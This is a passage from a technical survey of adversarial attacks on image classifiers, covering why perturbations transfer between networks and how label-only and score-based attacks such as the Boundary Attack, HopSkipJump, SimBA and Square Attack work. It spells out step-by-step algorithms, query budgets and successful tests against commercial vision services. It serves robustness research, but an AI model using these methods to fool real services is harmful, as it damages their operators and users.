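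A second explanation is that different models' decision boundaries lie close together. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved MNIST images in an adversarial direction until the substitute changed its label, which took an average L2 distance of 1.64. The target network's boundary along the same direction was on average only 0.32 away from the substitute's, so a perturbation about a fifth longer than the substitute requires would typically fool both. The gap was still only 0.63 when the target was adversarially trained. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of images from other classes, so the similarity isn't limited to adversarial examples.

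These distances also explain why the smallest perturbations transfer badly, since they stop just past the substitute's boundary and may not have reached the target's. Liu and colleagues found another reason when they plotted the labels around one photograph. The five networks gave the correct label in regions with closely matching outlines, but the region for VGG-16 contained a small hole. A perturbation that lands in the hole fools only VGG-16. The plot covers only one photograph and one two-dimensional slice of the image space, but it fits the distances on MNIST.

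A perturbation can transfer even when the target and the substitute have different gradient directions, because many other directions also raise the loss. Tramèr and colleagues proved that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each achieve a fraction α of the loss increase that the gradient direction achieves, as long as the image has that many pixels. For α = 0.2, that is up to 25 directions. With perturbations of L2 size 5, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled a simple MNIST network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second one. With convolutional networks, the usual type for images, about 15 directions fooled the substitute and only two of these also fooled the target.

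Demontis and colleagues turned the agreement between models into a formula. For an L2 perturbation of size ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

ε · cos θ · ‖g‖₂

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack has θ = 0 and achieves the full increase. The same reasoning gives a simple result for FGSM. Let p be the share of the target's total absolute gradient that lies at pixels where the two models have the same sign. These pixels raise the target's loss and the remaining ones lower it, so the net increase is

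ε · (2p − 1) · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the signs agree on 60% of the gradient by weight, the transferred step achieves a fifth of the white-box increase. At 50% it achieves nothing.

Demontis and colleagues checked the L2 version on models that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. When two models' gradients had a higher cosine, their perturbations were more similar and the transferred attack came closer to the white-box one. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 and described the gradients as almost orthogonal. Those values are still several times higher than chance, because a random direction in a space with about 150,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.0025. The gradient at the original image is also a poor guide to the loss at the far end of a step of 23 brightness levels. The formula is therefore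 most reliable for small perturbations and smooth models.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similar gradients and boundaries of separately trained networks to the data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. For an image x with label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network will learn faint patterns that predict the label well but reverse under a tiny change. Two networks trained on similar images will tend to learn the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool both.

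To test this, the researchers gave each training image a new label t and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict t. To a person, a picture of a dog labelled "cat" still looked like a dog with the wrong label. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it classified normal, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. If the perturbations had been quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing useful from them.

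The experiment shows that some perturbations carry real information about the classes, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues point to work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples whose perturbations carry no such information. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how separate robust and non-robust features are. In that study, a classifier that could learn only from non-robust features did well above chance on test images where only robust features were useful.

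The four accounts are compatible, since networks that rely on the same features would also have similar gradients and boundaries. But the evidence for them shares a limitation. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten theories of transfer and find that most are based on evidence from simple attacks, large perturbations and undefended targets. Transfer can also fail between vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which linear and quadratic models were both vulnerable, but adversarial examples made on one type did not fool the other.

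### How the substitute affects the result

Transfer FGSM can overstate a model's robustness. The gradient formula shows that the target's loss can rise slowly either because its own gradient is small or because that gradient points in a different direction from the substitute's. Only a small gradient would also protect the target from an attacker who finds a better direction.

Suppose two targets both have a flat decision boundary at an L2 distance of 0.5 from an image. An attacker who moves at an angle θ to the shortest path must travel 0.5/cos θ to cross the boundary. If the first target's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the substitute's, its label changes after a distance of 1. If the second target's gradient has a cosine of 0.1, the distance is 5. The second target looks five times as robust on the transfer test, even though the smallest perturbation that fools each target has the same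 size, 0.5.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-152 kept 25% accuracy when the FGSM examples came from VGG-16 and 46% when they came from GoogLeNet, with the same photographs and perturbation size. VGG-16 also worked better against ResNet-152 than the two smaller ResNets did, so a similar architecture did not guarantee a good substitute.

In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (2022), Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto found an equally strong dependence with a more capable attack. At each step it tried a substitute's gradient and used a query to check whether the target's scores had moved the right way. The figures below are for a version that gave up once no substitute's gradient helped:

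| Target network | Success with one substitute | Success with four substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 96.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 38.3% | 80.2% |

Most of the difference in robustness between Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 disappeared when the attacker had more models to choose from. Judging by the first column alone, Inception-v3 would seem much more robust.

In digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues, perturbations transferred better on average when the substitute was simpler and more strongly regularised, because its loss surface was smoother and changed less when the training data changed. Fooling these substitutes took larger perturbations than fooling complex ones, whose errors were often specific to one model. The amount of training data mattered surprisingly little, as substitutes trained on a fifth of the available images produced similar error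 rates in the targets.

A perturbation can also fool a target that doesn't resemble the substitute. In the same experiments, small L2 perturbations made on other types of model easily fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack worked because the target's rule was fragile, and almost any perturbation spread over the whole image would have triggered it.

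A defence is especially likely to benefit from a mismatch when the substitute is an ordinary network, because the substitute's training then resembles that of the undefended baseline more than that of the defended network. Djilani and colleagues confirm that perturbations transfer better between models with similar training. The transfer test of Attias and colleagues used an ordinary substitute, so some of the advantage they measured could come from different gradients instead of more distant boundaries. Repeating the test with a substitute trained with the same penalty as the defended network would help check this. If accuracy fell sharply, the original result depended heavily on the choice of substitute. A tester should try several substitutes and report the lowest accuracy for each ε.

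### What stronger transfer attacks add

The gradient can change a lot over a single large FGSM step. When Liu and colleagues steadily increased the perturbation to one photograph along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's prediction switched from right to wrong and back more than once. In the table of ImageNet results, FGSM left up to 13% of the images correctly labelled even when it used the target's own gradient.

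Taking many small steps instead of one, as PGD does, makes the attack stronger on the substitute but doesn't necessarily help it transfer, because an attack that fits one substitute too closely can exploit errors that other models don't share. When Liu and colleagues ran 100 steps of an optimiser, every image fooled the substitute, but other networks still labelled 5% to 39% of the images correctly. With a single step along the gradient and about the same average change per pixel, those networks labelled 7% to 25% correctly.

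Newer methods therefore alter the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on one model or one exact image:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Momentum | Each step combines the new gradient with those of earlier steps |
| Diverse inputs | The attacker computes gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image |
| Translation invariance | The attacker accounts for shifted copies of the image |
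| Admix | The attacker mixes other images into the input before computing the gradient |
| Variance tuning | Each step corrects for how much the gradient varies between iterations |
| Large geometric vicinity (LGV) | The attacker uses variations of the substitute that lie close to it |
| Ensemble | The attacker looks for one perturbation that fools several substitutes |

The momentum method, for instance, keeps a running total m of the gradients and moves by its sign:

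mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁) )

The constant μ sets how much of the earlier total remains, and clipping keeps the image within the permitted ε. If the gradient at a pixel keeps changing sign, its contributions largely cancel, while directions that persist over many steps build up. These persistent directions are more likely to reflect the broad shape of the loss than a local irregularity.

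Ensembles produced the largest gains in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They optimised perturbations against four of their five networks and tested them on the fifth, which labelled at most 6% of the images correctly. The average change was about 17 brightness levels, smaller than in their single-substitute tests. One-step FGSM against the same ensembles left 20% to 26% correct, so using many steps made the ensemble attack much stronger. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, the fifth network gave that label for 11% to 46% of the images, compared with at most 5% for perturbations of similar size from a single substitute.

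Recent transfer attacks need far smaller perturbations than FGSM. In ImageNet tests by Djilani and colleagues, with changes limited to 4 brightness levels per pixel, LGV succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended network but had very little success against an adversarially trained one. Liu and colleagues' transferred FGSM examples succeeded between 54% and 92% of the time, but with changes almost six times as large. The comparison is only approximate because the target networks were different, but it still shows that an undefended network can do well against transfer FGSM at a small ε and lose most of its accuracy to a better transfer attack at the same ε.

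## How does the Boundary Attack find a small perturbation from labels alone?

How well a transferred perturbation works depends on the substitute model it came from. An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a substitute, but when a query returns the same label as before, the attacker learns nothing about where the decision boundary lies. The attacker could push the image in a random direction until the label changes, but the perturbation would be far larger than necessary, as with Gaussian noise.

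Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting with an image that the target already mislabels, however little it resembles the original. It then moves the image closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The attacker therefore always has an adversarial example and can stop as soon as the perturbation is small enough.

### The algorithm

The attack has five steps:

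1. Draw every pixel value at random from the permitted range, and draw again if the target gives this image the original's label. For a targeted attack, start from any image that already gets the chosen label.
2. Draw a normal random number for every pixel value, and rescale these numbers so that their total length is a share s of the current distance r to the original.
3. Add them to the current image, and project the result onto the sphere of radius r around the original. The image has now moved sideways, without getting closer or farther away.
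4. Move the image towards the original by a share t of the distance.
5. Query the target. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise return to the previous one. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the current image is 10 away from the original, s is 0.1 and t is 0.01. The sideways step has length 1 and the inward step has length 0.1, so a successful round reduces the distance to 9.9. If t stayed at 0.01, 69 successful rounds would halve the distance.

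The attacker needs only a yes or no from each query, so almost any condition on the output can replace "wrong label". For example, the attacker could require that the correct label drop out of the top five.

### Choosing the step sizes

Long steps usually fail and short ones make little progress, so the attacker adjusts both step sizes during the search. The adjustment takes an extra query, which tests the sideways step before the image moves inward. The current image lies close to the boundary, so if the boundary is roughly flat at this scale, a random sideways step should land on either side about equally often. The attacker reduces the sideways step size s when far fewer than half of these steps keep a wrong label, and increases it when the share is close to half or higher.

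The attack adjusts the inward step size t in a similar way, shrinking it when too few inward steps succeed and increasing it when too many do. Near the original image the boundary typically looks flatter, and only very small inward steps succeed. The attack has converged when t approaches zero.

### Why convergence is slow

A flat boundary shows where the queries go. Let d be the distance from the original to the nearest point on the boundary, and suppose the current image lies on the boundary at distance r. After a sideways step, the largest inward step that keeps the label wrong is approximately

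t = z · s · √(r²/d² − 1) / √n − s²/2

where z is a standard normal number that differs from draw to draw. The first term is the room that a lucky sideways step creates. It contains 1/√n because most of a random step runs parallel to the boundary, as with Gaussian noise. The second term is a loss, because the sphere curves back towards the correct side. With the best choice of s, a draw with positive z allows

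t = z² · (r²/d² − 1) / (2n)

An ImageNet image of the usual size has 150,528 pixel values. When the current image is ten times as far from the original as the nearest boundary point is, a draw with z = 1 can shrink that distance by about one part in 3,000. When it is twice as far, the same draw can shrink the distance by only one part in 100,000. Large perturbations therefore shrink quickly, and most queries go into the last small improvements.

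Real boundaries also curve, so the search may end at a point that is closer to the original than nearby boundary points but not the closest of all. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, and the runs ended at essentially two points, at similar distances from the original, so the random start had little effect on the measured distance in that example.

### Comparison with white-box attacks

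Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with three that use the target's gradients. FGSM took a single step of the smallest size that changed the label. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to search for a small perturbation that produces a wrong label.

The score for each image is the average squared change across all its pixel values. The table gives the median score over 1,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and over 250 for ImageNet. A lower score means a stronger attack.

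| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

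In untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than FGSM on every network. It also did better than DeepFool on the two small datasets and better than Carlini-Wagner everywhere except MNIST, although Carlini-Wagner ran with its default settings and might have improved with tuning. In targeted attacks, Carlini-Wagner found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack on all three networks tested. The gap was largest on VGG-19, where the median was 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for Carlini-Wagner and 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the Boundary Attack.

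A score of 10⁻⁷ on ResNet-50 corresponds to a perturbation with an L2 size of about 0.12 and a typical change of 0.08 brightness levels per pixel value. Ordinary image files store whole brightness levels, so saving the picture in one would erase most of this change. Because the attack never uses gradients, it also found small perturbations on networks with defensive distillation, a defence that masks gradients.

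The Boundary Attack needed far more computation than DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, it needed 1.2 million forward passes, which compute the network's output, and no backward passes, which compute gradients. DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, and Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 of each.

When the target is an online service, each forward pass is a query. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) cites a limit of 1,800 requests per minute for Google's image service. At that rate, 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours. The paper also notes that a service could treat a burst of similar images as fraud and block it. An attacker who only wants a change that people can't see can stop much earlier.

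### The test on Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, one that could recognise over 500 brands and one that could recognise over 10,000 celebrities. They chose several photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to 100 by 100 pixels, and checked that Clarifai identified them correctly. An attack succeeded if Clarifai named a different brand or person, or none.

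Clarifai's models were generally harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. The average squared change was again around 10⁻⁷ for some images, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, but between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for most. Brendel and colleagues describe most of the resulting pairs as close to indistinguishable, with slightly noticeable noise in some. That seems generous for the largest changes, since Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an average squared change of 10⁻² and makes a picture look grainy. The attack can work on a commercial system, but a handful of selected photographs isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

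### HopSkipJump: learning from failed steps

When a step in the Boundary Attack produces the correct label, the attacker discards it. Chen and colleagues saw this as a waste, because a failed step also shows on which side of the boundary a point lies. Their attack, HopSkipJump, combines many such answers into an estimate of the direction that leads most directly across the boundary. Each round has three parts:

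1. Use a binary search between the current image and the original to find a point almost exactly on the boundary. This halves the remaining interval with every query.
2. Add small random steps in B directions u₁, …, u_B to that point and query each result. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and estimate the direction as

   g = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φᵢ − φ̄) uᵢ

   where φ̄ is the average answer. Subtracting it reduces the random error when most answers are the same.
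3. Move along g, halving the step until the label is wrong, and begin the next round.

B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so the estimates become more precise as the search goes on.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculated how accurate this kind of estimate is when the q random directions are perpendicular to each other. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is, on average,

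(1/n) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

With 100 directions the bracket equals about 64, so the typical cosine is eight times that of a single random direction. That still gives only about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. HopSkipJump therefore follows a very rough estimate of the best direction, but the improvement over random steps is large. The table shows the median L2 distances that Chen and colleagues measured for untargeted attacks:

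| Target | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. On MNIST, the two attacks ended up at almost the same distance. The Boundary Attack's distance on ImageNet fell by a factor of almost 12 between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so a large median distance may simply mean that the tester stopped too soon.

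### Fewer dimensions, better geometry and ray search

The formula of Xu and colleagues suggests that making n smaller would also save queries. The Biased Boundary Attack of 2019 replaces independent pixel noise with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics. QEBA estimates HopSkipJump's direction using only a limited set of patterns, such as those that vary slowly across the image. If the useful direction lies entirely within a sixteenth of the dimensions, searching only there makes the cosine four times as large. Smooth patterns would help less, or even hurt, if the target model were mostly sensitive to fine detail.

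Several later attacks assume that the boundary is nearly flat close to the original image. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, explains that GeoDA replaces the boundary with a flat surface and estimates which way it faces. SurFree makes the same assumption but skips the estimate. It tries new directions that would bring the adversarial image closer to the original if the boundary were flat.

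CGBA searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. No point on this arc is farther from the original than the current boundary point is. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane of the arc, the arc crosses it at the line's nearest point to the original. Because the search follows a curve, it can still find a crossing when the boundary bends.

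Ray search looks for the direction v with the smallest g(v), the distance the image can move along v before its label changes. Measuring g(v) exactly takes a binary search, but Sign-OPT needs only one query to check whether a small change to v makes g(v) larger or smaller. Xu and colleagues speed up this search with momentum, which carries part of each change in v over to the next. A second version of their attack also uses gradients from substitute models, so it needs more than labels.

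RayS adapts ray search to perturbations measured by L-infinity size. It considers only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, as FGSM does. It starts by raising every value, then reverses the change in one half of the image, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on. Before precisely measuring the distance to the boundary after a reversal, it makes one query at the shortest distance found so far. If the label there is still correct, the reversal can't help, and RayS tries the next one.

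### Query counts in 2026

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, kept the idea of reversing signs but chose a better starting direction. They derive it from the strength of different frequencies in the original image, without any queries, and then reverse whole patches of equal sign instead of cutting through them. The table gives untargeted success rates on 200 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target and changes limited to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels:

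| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS (2020) | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| Frequency-based start (2026) | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

Their attack also worked on labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, typically with only 10 to 20 queries.

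The figures in the HopSkipJump row look too low. Chen and colleagues reported a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so more than half of their images would have met the 0.05 limit. Different network weights or attack settings could explain the gap. Comparisons in papers that introduce a new attack may therefore exaggerate the field's progress, although the new attack's success within 50 queries doesn't depend on how well HopSkipJump was set up.

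For L2 perturbations, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, moved CGBA's semicircular search into the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that shortens an image to a code and reconstructs it. They decode the original and altered codes and add only the difference to the original image, which keeps most reconstruction errors out of the result. Their method needs a pretrained autoencoder as well as labels. The median distances below are for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, against a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches:

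| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 10,000 queries | Transformer, 1,000 queries | Transformer, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 34.90 | 3.10 | 40.48 | 3.43 |
| HopSkipJump | 23.87 | 3.41 | 24.26 | 3.75 |
| CGBA | 19.86 | 5.32 | 10.10 | 1.40 |
| Autoencoder search | 4.54 | 1.77 | 8.85 | 2.88 |

The autoencoder search found the smallest perturbations on ResNet-50, but on the transformer CGBA's were half as large with 10,000 queries. All of these distances are much larger than the 0.12 that the original Boundary Attack reached on its ResNet-50 when it ran to convergence. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it shows that the newer attacks' main advantage is needing fewer queries. The Boundary Attack is now a weak test at a few thousand queries, but it can still find very small perturbations if the tester can run a million.

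Targeted attacks remain much harder with labels alone, because a random direction seldom leads to one particular class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a picture of the target class and makes varied copies by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise. It uses the signs of the difference between each copy and the original image as a direction, tests each direction with one query, and passes the first one that works to RayS. On ImageNet, with a generous limit of 0.2 (51 brightness levels), it succeeded on 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump and none for RayS alone. With 30 pictures of the target class instead of one, its success rate rose to 77.4%. In untargeted attacks on the same network, with a limit of 0.03, it barely improved on RayS (93.9% against 93.4%).

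## How does SimBA use confidence scores to attack with few queries?

SimBA needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack because confidence scores show whether a change helped, even when the image is far from the decision boundary. Guo and colleagues implemented it in fewer than 20 lines of code, yet it fooled the regularised networks of Attias and colleagues.

### The algorithm

The attacker first chooses a step size ε and a set of search directions. Each direction is a pattern of pixel changes with an L2 length of 1, and all of them are perpendicular to each other, which makes the set an orthonormal basis. The search then has five steps:

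1. Query the original image and note the probability p of the correct label.
2. Draw a random direction q that the search hasn't used yet.
3. Add εq to the current image and query the result. If the probability of the correct label is now below p, keep the change.
4. Otherwise, subtract εq from the current image instead and query again. Keep this change if the probability is below p.
5. If neither change helped, discard the direction. Update p after every change kept, and repeat from step 2 until the label changes.

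Suppose the target model gives a photograph a probability of 0.62 for "cat". Adding εq raises this to 0.63, and subtracting it lowers it to 0.60, so the attacker keeps the subtraction after two queries. If exactly one sign works for each direction, and both signs are equally likely to be the one that works, the attacker needs 1.5 queries per direction on average. Guo and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 1.5. In a targeted attack, the attacker keeps the changes that raise the probability of the chosen label.

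### Why the directions are perpendicular

After k accepted steps, the perturbation δ is a sum of k directions, each multiplied by +ε or −ε. Its squared L2 size contains the square of every step and a cross term for every pair of steps. The cross terms are zero for perpendicular directions, so

‖δ‖₂² = ε² + ε² + … + ε² = kε²

and the L2 size is ε√k. Since the search may discard some directions, the size after trying T of them is at most ε√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 100 accepted steps give a size of 2, and 400 give a size of 4.

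SimBA draws each direction only once and keeps the directions perpendicular. Otherwise, two steps could point in opposite directions, cancelling and wasting their queries, or in the same direction, giving a combined length of 2ε instead of 1.41ε.

Under this bound, halving the step size ε allows four times as many steps at the same L2 size. If each step then lowers the probability by half as much, the total drop doubles. Halving ε therefore makes the perturbation more effective for its size, but requires about four times as many queries.

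### Why random directions are enough

By the linear approximation behind FGSM, a step along q changes the probability by ε times its gradient's component in that direction. One sign lowers the probability unless the component is zero. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a single step achieves very little. But the drops in probability add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the size of the perturbation grows only with its square root. After k accepted steps, the cosine between the perturbation and the most damaging direction is about

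0.8 · √(k/n)

where n is the number of pixel values. After 400 steps on an ImageNet picture, it is about 0.04, or 20 times that of a single random direction. If the model were exactly linear and SimBA worked through every pixel value, the result would be the FGSM perturbation. SimBA normally stops long before that because the decision boundary is close.

### Pixels or cosine waves

In the pixel basis, each step changes one colour value of one pixel, by 51 brightness levels at ε = 0.2, so the perturbation consists of sparse but sharp dots. Guo and colleagues describe this version as an L0 attack because it tries to change as few pixels as possible.

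The other basis comes from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all. A step of the same L2 length now spreads over the whole image. On one colour channel of a 224 by 224 image, it changes a typical pixel by about a quarter of a brightness level.

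Low-frequency steps are more likely than single-pixel steps to lower the correct label's probability. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, either adding or subtracting the step lowered it for 98% of randomly drawn DCT directions, but for only 73% of pixel directions. The average drop was almost proportional to the step size in both bases, and larger with DCT. The attack is therefore fairly insensitive to the step size ε, which mainly sets the balance between the number of queries and the size of the perturbation.

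### Results on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. They compared SimBA with two attacks that estimate the gradient from scores: the query-limited attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and Bandits, a later version that assumes neighbouring pixels and successive steps have similar gradients.

| Attack | Average queries | Average L2 size | Success rate |
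|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited attack | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA, pixels | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The median was 944 queries for SimBA and 582 for SimBA-DCT. The averages were much higher because a few difficult images took thousands of queries. The Boundary Attack averaged more than 120,000 queries in the same comparison, though it used only the predicted labels.

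With the low-frequency basis, SimBA fails on some images, and this problem is clearer in targeted attacks. SimBA-DCT had a lower median than the pixel version, at 4,854 queries against 7,038, but it still hadn't succeeded on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. Some images apparently have no suitable perturbation among the lowest frequencies. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the DCT basis gave no advantage, with a median of 312 queries against 297 for pixels.

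The number of queries needed also depended on the network. Pixel-based SimBA fooled DenseNet-121 on almost every image within 6,000 queries, but needed more than 10,000 for some images on Inception-v3.

The researchers also attacked Google Cloud Vision with 50 random images. The service returned scores only for its highest-ranked labels, so they counted an attack as successful if it removed all of the original top three. SimBA tried to lower the highest score among those three labels. Within 5,000 calls per image, which cost $7.50 at the time, it succeeded on 70% of the images, compared with 25% for a low-frequency version of the Boundary Attack. After one SimBA attack, the service's top labels for a picture of camera equipment were "weapon" and "gun". The test shows that SimBA can work without the full list of scores, although 50 images give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds.

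### What optimisation theory says about the cost

SimBA closely resembles a general optimisation method that Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*, analysed independently of adversarial attacks. To minimise a function f without gradients, their method draws a random direction s and moves to the best of three points:

xₜ₊₁ = whichever of xₜ, xₜ + αs and xₜ − αs gives the lowest f

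Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) proved in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* that SimBA is equivalent to this method if the attacker returns each direction to the pool after drawing it and always tests both signs. The original SimBA avoids repeated directions and often skips the query for the second sign, so the theory describes a slightly less efficient attack.

For a smooth function, Bergou and colleagues showed that the number of evaluations needed to push the gradient's size below τ grows in proportion to n/τ². Older methods that may test every direction before each move have a cost that grows with n². Alfarra and colleagues give a more specific bound for pixel directions. The expected sum of the gradient's absolute values falls below ρ at some point within B rounds of two queries each, if

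B > D / ((ρ/n − Mε/2) · ε)

Here D is the difference between the highest possible loss and the loss at the start, and M limits how fast the gradient can change. The bound is smallest when ε is close to ρ/(nM), which gives 2n²MD/ρ². For a gradient of fixed L2 length spread evenly over the pixels, the sum ρ grows with √n, so ρ² cancels one factor of n and the bound is linear in n, in agreement with Bergou and colleagues.

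According to this theory, larger images take more queries to attack, and a basis with fewer useful directions should reduce the number. The measurements fit this loosely. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, and SimBA's median query count for targeted attacks was 24 times as high, although the datasets also differ in their number of classes. The theory greatly overestimates the queries an attack needs, because it counts those required to reach a point where the loss is nearly flat, while an attacker only has to cross the decision boundary.

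### Where SimBA wastes queries

SimBA accepts any step that lowers the correct label's probability, whether that probability goes to one wrong label or is spread over many. Suppose the correct label, "cat", has a probability of 0.60 and "dog" has 0.30. A step that takes 0.05 from "cat" narrows the gap between them by 0.10 if "dog" receives all of it, but by only about 0.05 if it is spread over hundreds of other labels.

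Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this problem class drift. To prevent it, they run the attack normally for a few steps, then fix the highest-scoring wrong label as the target and accept only steps that raise its probability. On 100 ImageNet pictures, with changes limited to 8 brightness levels per pixel, this raised SimBA-DCT's success rate against ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%. The gain was smaller on a vision transformer (46% to 52%) and almost absent on AlexNet, an older and simpler network (77% to 78%). With a randomly chosen target, success on ResNet-50 fell to 14%, so the improvement depends on choosing a label that is already close.

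These success rates are far below the original 98.6% because of the strict pixel limit. Guo and colleagues limited the number of steps but not the change at any single pixel.

SimBA also can't undo a step that becomes harmful once other parts of the image have changed, because all later steps are perpendicular to it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) cites this limitation and the small step size as reasons for SimBA's high query counts.

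### Square Attack

Square Attack also proposes random changes and keeps those that help, but it uses the whole permitted perturbation from the start. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by either +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set the perturbation throughout the square to either +ε or −ε.
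3. Query the result and keep it if the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score has shrunk.
4. Repeat with squares that become smaller over time, until the label changes.

With 10,000 queries available on a 224 by 224 picture, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels wide to about 3. Later squares can correct earlier mistakes by overwriting them. The score gap also prevents most of the class drift, because it always includes the strongest rival's score. When Tariolle and Yger replaced it with a loss based only on the correct label, Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 98.7% to 85.0%.

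The square shape suits convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters. A 10 by 10 pixel block completely covers a 3 by 3 filter in 64 positions, and a 4 by 25 block does so in 46. In tests on ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. Starting from stripes instead of random noise reduced the median from 26 queries to 11.

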